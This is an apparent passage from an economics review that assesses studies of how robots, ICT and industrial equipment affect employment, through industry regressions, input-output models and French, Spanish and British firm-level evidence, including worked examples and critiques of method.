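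The other results are less robust. The fall in prices, on which the productivity effect partly depends, also shrinks by almost half and is no longer significant. The effect on wages turns from positive to negative. In the earlier version, which looks at manufacturing alone, estimates using the instrument no longer show a shift away from low-skilled workers. The second instrument fails because it relies on industries with more reaching and handling adding more robots, and in manufacturing they added fewer.

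### A positive link in Europe

Klenert, Fernandez-Macias and Antón (2020), in *Do robots really destroy jobs?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. The researchers, who work with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combined robot counts with employment data for European industries and found that industries that used more robots employed more people. The gain averaged five workers per robot between 1995 and 2015, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020).

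Klenert and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between the units they compared, but this does not remove the influence of a boom. The car industry has roughly half of Europe's industrial robots, according to a policy brief on the study by Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Marschinski (2020), so expanding car plants could produce much of the gain, as they probably did in Turkey. The working paper's summary refers to the "impact" of robots, while the summary of the journal version, *Do robots really destroy jobs?* (2023), uses the more cautious word "relationship".

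### Robots and ICT investment in the same industry

*Robots, ICT and employment* (Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the link between robots and jobs depends on what else an industry buys. The study comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and covers 301 country-industry pairs across 20 countries from 1995 to 2020. Bosone and colleagues describe the countries as EU members, but their charts include Norway and leave out Germany, which has more robots than any other European country.

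They measure robot adoption as the change in robots per worker over the 25 years. ICT investment is an industry's yearly spending on ICT as a percentage of its fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. An industry with €100 million of fixed assets would spend about €35,000 a year on ICT at the 10th percentile, €330,000 at the median and €1.1 million at the 90th percentile. The regressions include country and industry effects, which avoids comparing factories with farms.

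On their own, robots have no statistically significant link with employment. One more robot per 100 workers was associated with 0.6% more employment over the whole period, or about 0.6 jobs per robot. The 95% range runs from a loss of 0.1 jobs per robot to a gain of 1.3, which is well below the gain of five jobs per robot given in the summary of Klenert and colleagues' work.

ICT investment has a clearer positive link with employment. An extra percentage point of ICT investment, nearly the whole gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, was associated with about 6.5% more employment over 25 years. This link is no longer statistically significant when Bosone and colleagues control for how much each industry traded in 1995. The sample also leaves out most office-based services, where much ICT spending takes place.

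Bosone and colleagues then let the effect of robots vary in two ways. They separated industries that already had robots in 1995 from those that had none, and they added an interaction term, which is robot adoption multiplied by ICT investment. A regression without this term estimates one effect of robots for every industry. With it, the effect can rise or fall as ICT investment increases. For industries that already had robots, the result is

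change in employment for one more robot per 100 workers = 1.25% − 1.68% × ICT investment

where ICT investment is in percent of fixed assets. An industry that invests almost nothing in ICT gains about 1.2% more employment for each additional robot per 100 workers. Each extra percentage point of ICT investment lowers that figure by 1.68 points, so it reaches zero when ICT investment is about 0.75% of fixed assets:

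| ICT investment (% of fixed assets) | One more robot per 100 workers, over 25 years | A one-standard-deviation rise in robots, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 (10th percentile) | +1.2% | +0.8 points |
| 0.33 (median) | +0.7% | +0.5 points |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.14 (90th percentile) | −0.7% (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| 2.0 | −2.1% | −1.4 points |

The last column gives the change in annual employment growth, as Bosone and colleagues do for their main results. (The median figure is calculated from their estimates.) These numbers look large because they reflect a very large rise in robots, which the estimates imply is about 17 per 100 workers. South Korean manufacturing as a whole has about 11 per 100. The effect per robot is much more modest, with roughly 1.2 jobs gained at the 10th percentile of ICT investment and 0.7 lost at the 90th.

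The evidence for a gain at low ICT investment is stronger than the evidence for a loss at high investment. The effect is significantly positive when ICT investment is below 0.5% of fixed assets, as it is in about two-thirds of the sample. It is significantly negative only above 1.4%, a range that includes just 5% of observations, or about 15 of the 301 pairs. The often-quoted fall of 0.4 points occurs at 1.14%, below that threshold. Fewer than a quarter of all pairs had robots in 1995, so the clearly negative range may depend on a handful of industries.

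For industries with no robots in 1995, the estimated effect of adding them is positive at every level of ICT investment. It rises with investment, from just under 0.2 points a year at the 10th percentile to 0.4 at the 90th, but neither the effect of robots nor their interaction with ICT investment is significant in that regression. Bosone and colleagues suggest that firms new to robots have to hire and train people to use them, while firms whose workers already know the technology can more easily replace staff with more robots.

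The split between the two groups may not separate new users of robots from experienced ones. In the study's charts, only Italy, France, Sweden, Finland and Norway appear to have had robots in 1995, and they are also the only countries in the sample with IFR figures by industry for the whole period since 1993. Denmark counts as having no robots, although Acemoglu and Restrepo chose it for their instrument because it was ahead of the United States in robotics. Many of the zeros are therefore probably missing data. If so, the split mostly separates five countries from the other 15, and it is weak evidence of what happens as an industry gains experience with robots. The interaction is not significant when all industries are in one group, so the result depends on the split.

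Bosone and colleagues also find this pattern when they look at 2000–2020, control for trade, or use total hours instead of the number of workers. The similar result for hours suggests that firms changed how many people they employed, not how long each person worked.

These results are correlations, because the study has no instrumental variable. Growing industries could explain the gains, and struggling industries could explain the losses if they spend heavily on both robots and computers while cutting staff.

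### When job losses look like automation

Robots per worker can rise without anyone buying a robot. If a factory with 10 robots and 100 workers lays off 50 people because a customer goes bankrupt, its ratio rises from 10 robots per 100 workers to 20. In a regression of employment on this ratio, the layoffs will appear as job losses associated with automation. Bosone and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the same conclusions when they use the change in the number of robots instead. Other studies avoid the problem by dividing the number of robots by employment at the start of the period.

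The problem is more serious for Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, which finds a clear negative link. Mammadov studied year-to-year changes in 18 industries across 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019. When robots per worker rose by 1%, employment was 0.21% lower. But the measure divides each year's robots by the same year's employment, so a fall in employment raises it automatically. If changes in robots and employment were completely unrelated, a simple regression would still give

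estimate = −(variance of employment growth) ÷ (variance of employment growth + variance of robot growth)

This equals −0.21 when the variance of employment growth is about a quarter of the variance of robot growth. Mammadov's regressions include other controls, so the formula is only a guide, but an estimate of this size can arise even if robots destroyed no jobs. Robots also had no significant link with output or wages.

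Mammadov finds smaller job losses in industries whose work overlaps more with what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Mammadov estimates that a 1% rise in robots per worker goes with 0.29% lower employment in manufacturing but only 0.04% lower in communication, and suggests that AI helps workers move to tasks that complement the machines. However, each industry's AI score is the same in 1994 as in 2019, so it mainly separates office work from manual work and cannot reflect when firms adopted AI. Mammadov also treats all of manufacturing as one industry, and so cannot use the differences between industries such as car making and textiles that other robot studies rely on.

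### Effects by age and sex

Even when an industry's total employment does not change, some groups may lose jobs while others gain them. Albinowski and Lewandowski (2022), in *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes*, examined this in 14 European countries between 2010 and 2018, using employers' records on 21 million workers. They divided each industry's workers into eight groups by age and sex and estimated how robots and ICT changed each group's share of the jobs. The instruments were robot and ICT adoption by the same industry in other European countries. The table shows the effects in percentage points:

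| Group | One more robot per thousand workers | €1,000 more ICT capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Women 20–29 | +0.25 | +0.13 (weakly significant) |
| Women 30–49 | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.20 (weakly significant) |
| Women 50–59 | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Women 60 and over | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Men 20–29 | −0.11 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Men 30–49 | −0.31 | −0.12 (not significant) |
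| Men 50–59 | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Men 60 and over | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

Robots reduced the share of men aged 30 to 49 but not the share of older men. Albinowski and Lewandowski attribute this difference to long-serving employees being harder to dismiss. The German and Italian studies also found that robots harmed established workers less than newcomers. Among men under 50, robots did the most harm to those in routine manual jobs.

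ICT had its clearest negative effect on women aged 60 and over, especially those in office and professional jobs. Albinowski and Lewandowski suggest these women had fewer of the computer skills employers wanted. The gain for women in their twenties is less certain because it falls from 0.13 to 0.03 points when the regression uses a single eight-year change instead of two four-year changes.

Over the whole period, ICT changed the make-up of the workforce much more than robots did. Most industries bought ICT, but more than three-quarters of the observations had no robots. Neither technology had a clear effect on any group's pay relative to the industry average.

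These estimates cannot show whether the industries gained or lost jobs. The eight shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. If an industry halved its workforce by cutting every group in the same proportion, none of the shares would change. Albinowski and Lewandowski also leave out changes in the relative size of industries. If automation moves work from factories, which employ more men, to services such as care, which employ more women, men's and women's employment could change even if the mix of men and women within each industry stayed the same.

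## Input-output studies: tracing jobs through supply chains

Input-output studies follow purchases from one industry to the next to try to count the jobs at suppliers, customers and shops that industry regressions miss. Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel Prize for developing the method, used it in the 1980s to project how computers would affect American jobs. Such projections depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions about demand. More recent studies combine input-output tables with regressions to estimate how industries affect each other. They tend to find net job gains but give only weak evidence that technology caused them.

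### From a table of purchases to a number of jobs

Suppose an economy has two industries, manufacturing and services. For each €1 million of output, manufacturers buy €0.20 million of services, and service firms buy €0.25 million of goods. Households and other final buyers want €130 million of goods and €164 million of services, which economists call final demand. Each industry must produce enough for both the other industry and the final buyers:

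goods output = 0.25 × services output + 130

services output = 0.20 × goods output + 164

The solution is €180 million of goods and €200 million of services. With many industries, the same calculation is

x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹y

where x lists each industry's output, y lists final demand, A is the table of purchases per unit of output, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The term (I − A)⁻¹, called the Leontief inverse, adds up every round of purchases. Making €1 million of goods takes €0.20 million of services, which take €0.05 million of goods, which take €0.01 million of services, and so on.

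The last step is to multiply each industry's output by the number of workers it needs per unit. If both industries need 10 workers per €1 million of output, the economy has 3,800 jobs.

Now suppose manufacturers install machines that halve their labour to 5 workers per €1 million. They also hire outside firms to program and maintain the machines, which doubles their purchases of services to €0.40 million. The table shows the result for different levels of final demand for goods, with output in millions of euros at the original prices.

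| Case | Goods output | Services output | Manufacturing jobs | Service jobs | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 180 | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| After, final demand unchanged | 190 | 240 | 950 | 2,400 | 3,350 |
| After, final demand for goods up 21% | 220 | 252 | 1,100 | 2,520 | 3,620 |
| After, up 35% | 240 | 260 | 1,200 | 2,600 | 3,800 |
| After, up 48% | 260 | 268 | 1,300 | 2,680 | 3,980 |

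With final demand unchanged, manufacturing loses 850 jobs and services gain 400, so the economy loses 450. How many of those jobs return depends on how much more people buy. If a worker costs €60,000 a year, manufacturers save €0.30 million on wages for each €1 million of output and spend €0.20 million more on services, so their costs fall by 10%. If prices fell by the same 10%, final demand for goods would have to rise by 35% to restore all the jobs, unless people also bought more services.

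The input-output table cannot show whether that would happen, because the researcher has to supply the figure for final demand. The calculation also assumes that each industry buys its inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost, and that firms can always find the workers they need.

### Leontief and Duchin's projections for the United States

Leontief and Duchin applied the method to American automation in *The impacts of automation on employment, 1963-2000* (1984), which they turned into a book two years later. In one scenario, technology stayed as it was in 1980. In the other two, computers and computer-controlled machines spread through factories and offices, slower in one and faster in the other. In all three, the economy had to meet the same final demand.

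In the fastest scenario, the economy would need about 11 million (roughly 9%) fewer workers in 1990 than with 1980 technology, and about 20 million (roughly 12%) fewer in 2000, after counting the extra workers needed to make the computers. Office work would change most. Clerical workers' share of all jobs would fall from about 18% in 1978 to about 11% in 2000, while the share of professionals would grow. Production workers would roughly keep their share, because firms would need people to build the new equipment.

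The 20 million was the difference between two scenarios in which employment grew. Leontief and Duchin did not expect automation to cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly to the new technologies. American employment rose from about 99 million in 1980 to 119 million in 1990 and 137 million in 2000. This growth does not disprove the projected labor savings, because nobody can observe how many people the economy of 2000 would have employed with 1980 technology.

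The projections for occupations are easier to check. Clerical work's share of employment fell from about 16% in 1983 to 14% in 2000, according to official household survey figures, which define clerical work slightly differently, even though the number of clerical jobs rose by more than 2 million. Leontief and Duchin were right that the share would fall, but they expected a much steeper decline.

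*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) called the projections too pessimistic long before the outcome was known. Its main objection was that Leontief and Duchin took final demand from government forecasts and assumed that automation would not change it. This leaves out the productivity effect, such as the extra business a bank gains when computers let it cut prices, and any new services that computers make possible. The assumption of fixed demand was the main reason the projected labour savings looked like lost jobs, as in the second row of the table above, where the economy loses 450 jobs only because nobody buys more.

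The assumption of fixed demand explains the error about clerical work less fully, since extra demand creates jobs in other occupations too. Hunt and Hunt also thought forecasters exaggerated how much labour office machines would save and overlooked the growing amount of information firms had to process for each unit of output. American employers added about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. Hunt and Hunt attributed about 3 million to general economic growth and 600,000 to the rapid growth of industries with many clerical workers. At most 450,000 came from increases in the clerical share of industries' workforces. In finance, the clerical share was already falling, but the industry's growth and general economic growth together added more than six times as many clerical jobs as that fall removed.

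Hunt and Hunt, in turn, were too optimistic. They found it hard to believe that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than average over the following decade. Between 1983 and 2000, clerical jobs grew by about 14%, while total employment grew by about 34%.

### Jobs from building and using broadband

Governments and telecommunications firms often use input-output tables to estimate how many jobs a new network will create. In 2010, Raul Katz and colleagues did this for plans to invest nearly €36 billion in faster broadband in Germany over ten years. They projected 968,000 additional jobs, 541,000 from building the network and 427,000 from using it.

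The figure of 541,000 jobs comes from an input-output table. About half of these jobs are digging trenches and installing equipment. The rest are at suppliers, and at the shops and other businesses where all these workers spend their wages.

Spending €36 billion on 541,000 jobs comes to about €67,000 per job, which would pay for only about a year of work. The 541,000 is therefore better read as years of work spread over a decade, or an average of about 54,000 jobs at a time until construction ends.

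Katz and colleagues derived the second figure from German counties, not from the table. They estimated how employment growth varied with broadband use across the counties, then applied that relationship to the planned network. As with other local comparisons of broadband, the estimate may include growth that would have happened anyway, and Czernich's German study found no fall in unemployment from broadband.

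Neither figure is a net employment effect. If firms or the government would otherwise have spent the €36 billion on roads or machinery, that spending would also have supported jobs. Builders and engineers may leave other projects to work on the network. Once the network is running, online sellers may take customers from local shops, and firms may use faster connections to automate office work. A net figure would subtract the jobs lost in these ways from the 968,000.

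### Productivity gains at suppliers and customers

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used regressions to estimate the responses that Leontief and Duchin had to assume. They studied 28 industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They measured technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. For each industry in a country, they used average productivity growth in the same industry abroad, because errors in measuring the country's own employment would otherwise distort both its productivity and its employment figures.

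They first estimated how employment in an industry changed when productivity rose in that industry, among its suppliers and among its customers. The Leontief inverse determined how much weight each supplier and customer received, including indirect ones. A second regression estimated how employment grew when the rest of the national economy produced more. Combining these estimates with actual productivity growth gave the following effects on total employment:

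| Where the jobs change | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| The industry that becomes more productive | −0.22% |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35% |
| Industries that sell to it | +0.05% |
| All industries, through higher final demand | +0.30% |
| Total | +0.48% |

Over the 37 years, productivity growth directly reduced employment by about 8% but raised it by nearly 20% overall. For comparison, employment in these industries grew by an average of 1.3% a year.

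Most of the job gains through supply chains went to customers, because a more productive supplier can sell them cheaper or better inputs. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport were important sources of these gains because they supply service industries that employ many people. A regression without supply links would include a telephone company's job cuts but miss the jobs that cheaper calls helped create at its customers.

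The model also fits the historical data better with the extra links. The direct effect alone explains 34% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to employment growth. Adding suppliers and customers raises this to 45%, and adding final demand raises it to 61%. This better fit does not show that productivity growth caused the extra jobs.

The final-demand estimate is the weakest part. It comes from a regression that omits the first regression's controls for country, year and business cycle. Output and employment also rise together when immigration or a higher birth rate brings more people into the workforce, and Autor and Salomons measure the number of jobs, not the share of people employed. Without the final-demand effect, the total falls from 0.48% to 0.18% a year.

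In a comment published with the paper, Richard Rogerson argued that the method cannot reliably measure causes because the regressions do not account for how many people want to work. Higher productivity raises wages, which may draw some people into work, but it also makes people richer, which may lead others to work less. In a standard model where these responses cancel out, productivity has no effect on total employment, however much it moves jobs between industries.

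Productivity is also an imperfect measure of technology. In a second comment, John Haltiwanger pointed out that productivity fell over the whole period in 45% of the American industries, though their technology can hardly have got worse. Productivity can fall because of measurement errors, regulation or the exhaustion of a mine. It can also fall temporarily while new firms experiment with a new technology, so a five-year delay may be too short to capture the effect on jobs.

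Even if the estimates are right, they do not isolate the effect of robots or computers. Total factor productivity also rises when a firm organises its work better or designs a better product, and Autor and Salomons say they cannot separate automation from these other sources.

### Robots in global value chains

*Robotisation, Employment and Industrial Growth Intertwined Across Global Value Chains* (Ghodsi, Reiter and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to robots in 41 countries, including emerging economies, between 2000 and 2014. It also included suppliers and customers abroad, which Autor and Salomons had left out, so its estimates can capture the effect of a German carmaker's robots on a parts factory in Romania. It controlled for total factor productivity to separate the effects of robots from those of other improvements.

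The table shows the estimated effect on employment across all the countries from the growth in robots in each place:

| Where firms added robots | Effect on employment per year |
|---|---|
| The industry itself | +0.14% |
| Its domestic suppliers | +0.18% (not significant) |
| Its foreign suppliers | +0.06% (not significant) |
| Its domestic customers | −0.30% (weakly significant) |
| Its foreign customers | +0.24% (not significant) |
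| Total | +0.32% (weakly significant) |

Employment grew by 1.7% a year over the period, so robots would account for almost a fifth of that growth. But the total depends on some estimates that are individually too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Counting only the two estimates that are at least weakly significant turns the gain into a loss of 0.16% a year.

Autor and Salomons found that jobs disappeared in the industry that became more productive, but Ghodsi and colleagues found that industries that added robots gained jobs while their domestic suppliers lost them. Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that the new machines may need fewer inputs, or that firms use them for work they previously bought from suppliers. For example, if a furniture maker's robots can cut wood to size, the sawmill loses that work.

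Much of the effect occurs outside the industries that use robots. Robots in manufacturing account for 0.21 points of the 0.32-point total, but only 0.13 points occur in manufacturing. Services without robots gain 0.07 points. An ordinary industry comparison would treat those services as unaffected and could use them as a benchmark.

The study has no instrument for robots, so the positive direct effect could arise because growing industries buy more robots. It also measures percentage growth in the number of robots, so a rise from 10 robots to 20 counts the same as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000. Most of the estimated employment gain comes from emerging economies, where robot numbers were growing quickly, often from a low base. China and similar countries were expanding their factories at the same time for many other reasons.

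The total is also incomplete. Ghodsi and colleagues control for anything that affects all of a country's industries in a given year, which removes the effects of recessions but also any general rise in spending that robots cause. Unlike Autor and Salomons, they do not estimate final demand separately. An average for 41 countries can also hide large losses in some of them, such as those Faber found in Mexico's export plants.

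Ghodsi and colleagues also tested whether Autor and Salomons's productivity results hold in their own data. In the same rich countries, productivity growth again reduced employment in the industry itself and raised it among domestic customers, though both effects were smaller. With all 41 countries, neither effect was statistically significant. Ghodsi and colleagues conclude that the choice of countries matters, but they also shortened the time lags, added industries, used more detailed industry controls and stopped giving larger industries more weight. Any of these changes could have contributed to the different results.

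*Robots shoring patterns and employment*, which covers 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries in the decade before 2018, also finds that output, value added and employment rose by about the same proportion in industries where firms adopted robots. These industries therefore needed about as many workers per unit of output as before, which is surprising because robots are meant to save labour. It may mean that expanding industries were buying more of every input, including robots.

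Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, look at a wider range of technologies, using the patent-based classification that Prytkova and colleagues developed. Bontadini and colleagues split employment growth in each supply chain into three parts, which correspond to the ingredients of the two-industry example: changes in labour productivity (which determines workers per unit of output), in purchases between industries and in final demand. They find that job growth is correlated with exposure to only some digital technologies, though the correlation could reflect which supply chains were already growing.

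## Firms that automate, their competitors and total employment

Input-output studies treat each industry as a single unit, so they cannot show which firms within it gained or lost jobs. Most studies of individual firms find that firms employ more people after they automate, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses in the American areas most exposed to robots. These findings may differ because automated firms take customers from competitors, which then cut jobs, or because firms buy robots when they are already growing. Three teams have tested these explanations with similar data on French manufacturers, and they disagree about whether automation creates jobs.

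### How a growing firm can shrink its industry

Suppose a furniture maker employs 100 people, each of whom makes 10 tables a year. Its competitors employ 200 people who work at the same rate. The firm installs robots, which raise output to 12 tables per worker. It cuts its price and sells 1,320 tables, so it now needs 110 workers. Of the 320 extra tables, 170 go to people who would not otherwise have bought one, and 150 to people who would have bought from a competitor. The competitors need 15 fewer workers, so the industry loses 5 jobs even though the firm with robots gains 10.

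Employment has risen by 10% at the firm with robots and fallen by 7.5% at the others. A researcher who treats the other firms as unaffected would conclude that robots raised employment by 17.5%.

The national result also depends on where the competitors are:

| Who loses the 150 sales | Firm with robots | Domestic competitors | Foreign competitors | Total at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only domestic firms | +10 | −15 | 0 | −5 |
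| One-third domestic, two-thirds foreign | +10 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Only foreign firms | +10 | 0 | −15 | +10 |

The world's furniture makers lose 5 jobs in every row.

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, use a model to show when a firm that automates will hire. For each extra percentage point of tasks that machines take over, the firm's employment changes by about

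(σ − 1) × ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − κ) percent

where σ is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%, w/r is the cost of a worker relative to a machine for the same task, and κ is the share of tasks that machines already do. If machines do 20% of the tasks and a worker costs 1.5 times as much as a machine, employment rises by about 0.4% when σ is 5 and falls by about 0.4% when σ is 3.

σ is lower when all the firms in an industry cut prices together, because customers have less reason to switch between them. The same is true of the European regions in Gregory and colleagues' model. With a σ of 1, the formula gives a loss of 1.25%. Foreign trade raises σ for a domestic industry, because customers can switch from imports to its products.

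### Three definitions of automation

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, used customs records, suppliers' client lists, a government survey and tax files to identify French firms that bought industrial robots. Bonfiglioli and colleagues used only customs records, which leave out robots bought from French suppliers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, mainly used the value of all industrial machines and tools in firms' accounts. The estimates below come from the June 2022 version of their paper, which they have revised several times.

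| Study | What counts as automation | Years | Employment at the firm | Employment in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Buying a robot | 2010–2015 | Rises | Falls |
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Importing a robot | 1994–2013 | Falls, after removing the effect of demand | Not estimated |
| Aghion and colleagues | Investing in industrial equipment | 1995–2017 | Rises | Rises |

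### Losses at competitors

Only 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers that Acemoglu and colleagues studied bought robots, but these firms accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. They included 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers and 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten or fewer. Total hours worked grew by about 11% more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms in the same industry, or by about 5% more when larger firms get more weight.

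To estimate the effect on competitors, the researchers compared firms in the same main industry that sell different mixes of products. For example, two firms may mainly make metal fittings, but one may also sell car parts, a market where more of its competitors have robots. When the share of a firm's markets held by competitors with robots rose by 10 percentage points, the hours worked at the firm fell by 2.5%.

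The total effect on employment combines the two estimates:

(0.035 × 0.20) + (−0.250 × 0.156) = 0.007 − 0.039 = −0.032

The first bracket is the 3.5% employment gain at firms with robots, multiplied by their 20% share of employment. The second is the loss at competitors. It uses 0.156 instead of 0.20 because firms with robots hold part of their own markets. Together, these estimates imply that robots reduced manufacturing employment by 3.2%.

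This total is very uncertain. The 95% range for the competitor effect implies a loss of between 0.6% and 7.2% of employment. At the low end, the gain at firms with robots would cancel the loss. In the *Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"*, the total loss is only 1.2% when the regression compares firms within broader industries. Direct comparisons of industries give losses of 1.4% to 2.9%, none of them significant at the 5% level.

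The estimates also use no instrumental variable, so something other than robots could explain them. For example, a firm with a popular new product may buy robots, hire staff and take customers from its competitors, all because of the product. In the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues describe the overall result only as a negative "association". Their data cover only firms that operated throughout the period, which leaves out jobs at new firms and at competitors that closed.

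### Robots and growing demand

Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that growing demand explains why firms with robots appear to add jobs. They studied 57,110 manufacturers with more than ten employees, 859 of which imported robots. After a firm started importing robots, its employment was about 11% higher relative to other firms in its industry. But these firms had already been growing faster than the others in the five years before, and their lead gradually narrowed afterwards.

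The researchers therefore looked for firms that had a technical reason to automate, whatever their sales. They multiplied two measures from the start of the period:

exposure = share of the firm's jobs that robots could do × robots as a share of capital at other firms in its industry

The second measure is on a roughly logarithmic scale. Both parts matter, because a firm that employs many assemblers will not automate if no robot suits its industry, and a firm that contracts out its assembly has little use for robots, even in car-making.

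More exposed firms were more likely to import robots, and their employment grew more slowly. Moving from an industry at the 25th percentile of robot use to one at the 75th lowered annual employment growth by 0.36 percentage points more at a firm with many replaceable jobs than at one with few. Over ten years, that adds up to a gap of about 3.6%.

In a rough calculation, Bonfiglioli and colleagues split the faster growth of robot importers, 2.4 percentage points a year, into a 5.3-point gain from demand and a 2.8-point loss from robots. The sizes of these effects are not credible, because they depend on a weakly significant estimate that firms adopting robots because of their exposure lose more than 40% of their workforce each year.

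A more serious problem is that the job loss is just as large when the researchers drop every robot importer from the sample, which leaves 98% of the firms. Some of those firms will have bought robots in France, but Acemoglu and colleagues, who also counted domestic purchases, found that fewer than 3% of manufacturers with more than ten workers bought a robot between 2010 and 2015. The exposure measure may therefore reflect another threat to unskilled factory jobs, such as cheap imports. Firms could also have cut jobs because they lost business to competitors with robots, but then the jobs would have disappeared at firms that did not automate.

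### Is industrial equipment automation?

Aghion and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of demand and still found job gains. Their instrument relies on French firms tending to keep the same foreign suppliers of machinery. If Dutch makers of food machinery win more orders elsewhere in Europe, their machines have probably become better or cheaper. French firms that already bought from them will benefit more than firms that bought from, say, Italian makers. A 10% rise in the value of a firm's equipment for this reason raised its employment by about 3.7%. The method fails if the Dutch orders came from a boom in food demand that also helped French firms, but they found no sign that the firms that benefited had already been growing faster.

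Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute this result to the broad definition of equipment. They argue that robots take over workers' tasks, while many other machines make workers more productive. When they widened their own measure to include other machines for lifting, handling, loading and welding, the job loss was no longer statistically significant.

This test only partly supports their argument. The loss did not turn into a gain, and even the wider measure covers far less than all industrial equipment. The loss also stopped being significant when they counted only robots but measured each industry's use of them with American data from the IFR. Their result therefore depends on how they measure robot use as well as on whether they include other machines.

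In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2021), Aghion and colleagues used "automation" for all their measures of industrial equipment. The 2022 version of the paper calls the broad measure "modern manufacturing capital" and adds a narrower one, covering 185 types of imported machine, such as robots, computer-controlled tools and automatic conveyors.

Aghion and colleagues also looked only at imported robots and report that employment rose after firms made large purchases of them. That comparison has no instrument, so the rise could reflect growing firms buying robots. Their estimates with an instrument use the narrower list to identify foreign suppliers but measure the effect of all industrial equipment. They cite research showing that robots make up less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, so the average machine could create jobs even if robots destroy them.

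### Gains for a whole industry

Aghion and colleagues repeated their analysis for 257 narrow industries, such as plastic sheets and metal structures. The industry totals reflect any jobs lost at domestic competitors, as well as jobs at firms that opened or closed. A 10% rise in the value of an industry's equipment raised its employment by about 9%, or by about 6% at firms that existed throughout the period.

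The estimated effect on the industry is two and a half times as large as the effect on the firm. This is surprising, because the industry effect should be the smaller one if firms that invest take business from domestic competitors. Aghion and colleagues describe the two estimates as statistically indistinguishable, though their 95% confidence intervals barely overlap.

Their explanation is that the competitors who lost business were mostly abroad. In industries with above-average import competition, a 10% increase in equipment was associated with 4.0% more employment between 1996 and 2017. In other industries, the increase in employment was 1.7% and not statistically significant. For individual firms, the gain was similar in both groups, as expected if trade affects only which competitors lose business. The conclusion is the same in the 2023 version of the paper.

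The pattern fits the explanation, but these comparisons use no instrumental variable, and the gap between 4.0% and 1.7% could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, French industry gained jobs partly because foreign industries lost them, just as Mexican export plants lost jobs when American firms installed robots.

Aghion and colleagues also estimated the effect on domestic competitors directly. When one firm's equipment rose by 10%, employment at the other firms in its broad industry fell by about 0.1%. This fall may mostly result from how the effect was measured. The regression compares firms within the same industry and period, and competitors' employment is the industry total minus the firm's own. A firm that hires more than others in its industry will therefore appear to have competitors that hire less, even if it took no business from them. The industry totals are a better guide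 to domestic losses.

### Spain, the Netherlands and Britain

Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers, using survey answers on whether each firm had robots. Firms that adopted robots hired more people, while employment fell at competing firms. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their findings for France match these results.

In the Netherlands, James Bessen and colleagues linked firms' spending on outside automation services to records of individual workers. More workers left a firm after its spending rose sharply. Bonfiglioli and colleagues see this as support for their finding of job losses, but a count of departures does not show whether the firm became smaller. A firm that loses 20 workers and hires 30 has grown, even if some of the 20 are still out of work.

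Competitors gained jobs too in Britain, according to *Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025), published by the University of Warwick's CAGE research centre. The paper uses a telephone survey of manufacturing sites that covers about 80% of British manufacturing employment. A media company runs the survey to sell advertising and sales leads. The survey records how many computer-controlled machine tools each plant has and, in later years, whether it uses robots.

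A plant's employment rose by about 6% in the four years after it got its first computer-controlled tools and by about 8% after its first robots, compared with plants in the same industry that had not adopted them. Employment grew by about 9% at plants that added to the computer-controlled tools they already had, while production workers' share of jobs there fell by around 8 percentage points. Baksy and colleagues suggest that firms need time to learn how to reorganise work around the machines.

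Four years after a plant adopted or added computer-controlled tools, employment at other plants in its industry was about 3% higher. The estimate for robots was also positive, but smaller and not statistically significant. Baksy and colleagues suggest that lower prices may have expanded the whole market, or that other firms learned from the plant that automated.

The rise in competitors' employment after a plant adopts computer-controlled tools is too large for that plant alone to have caused. The average plant with these tools employs 79 people, so a 6% rise is about 5 jobs. If the other plants in its industry employ 5,000 people, a 3% rise is 150 jobs. More likely, orders increased across the industry, so many plants bought machines and hired staff at about the same time. Baksy and colleagues point out that competitors' employment was not already rising before the plant automated. That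 rules out an earlier boom but not one that began in the same year, and they do not claim that their results are strictly causal.

They also found that total employment was higher four years later in industries where the share of employees working at plants with robots had risen sharply. But this share also rises when a plant that already has robots hires more staff, so some of these industries may count as automating only because their largest plants were growing.

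### What a count of net jobs must include

A study of firms is evidence about net employment only if it also counts jobs at new firms and at competitors, including competitors that close. It must also separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the growth in orders that led firms to buy them. Aghion and colleagues come closest to meeting both conditions, but they study equipment in general rather than robots.

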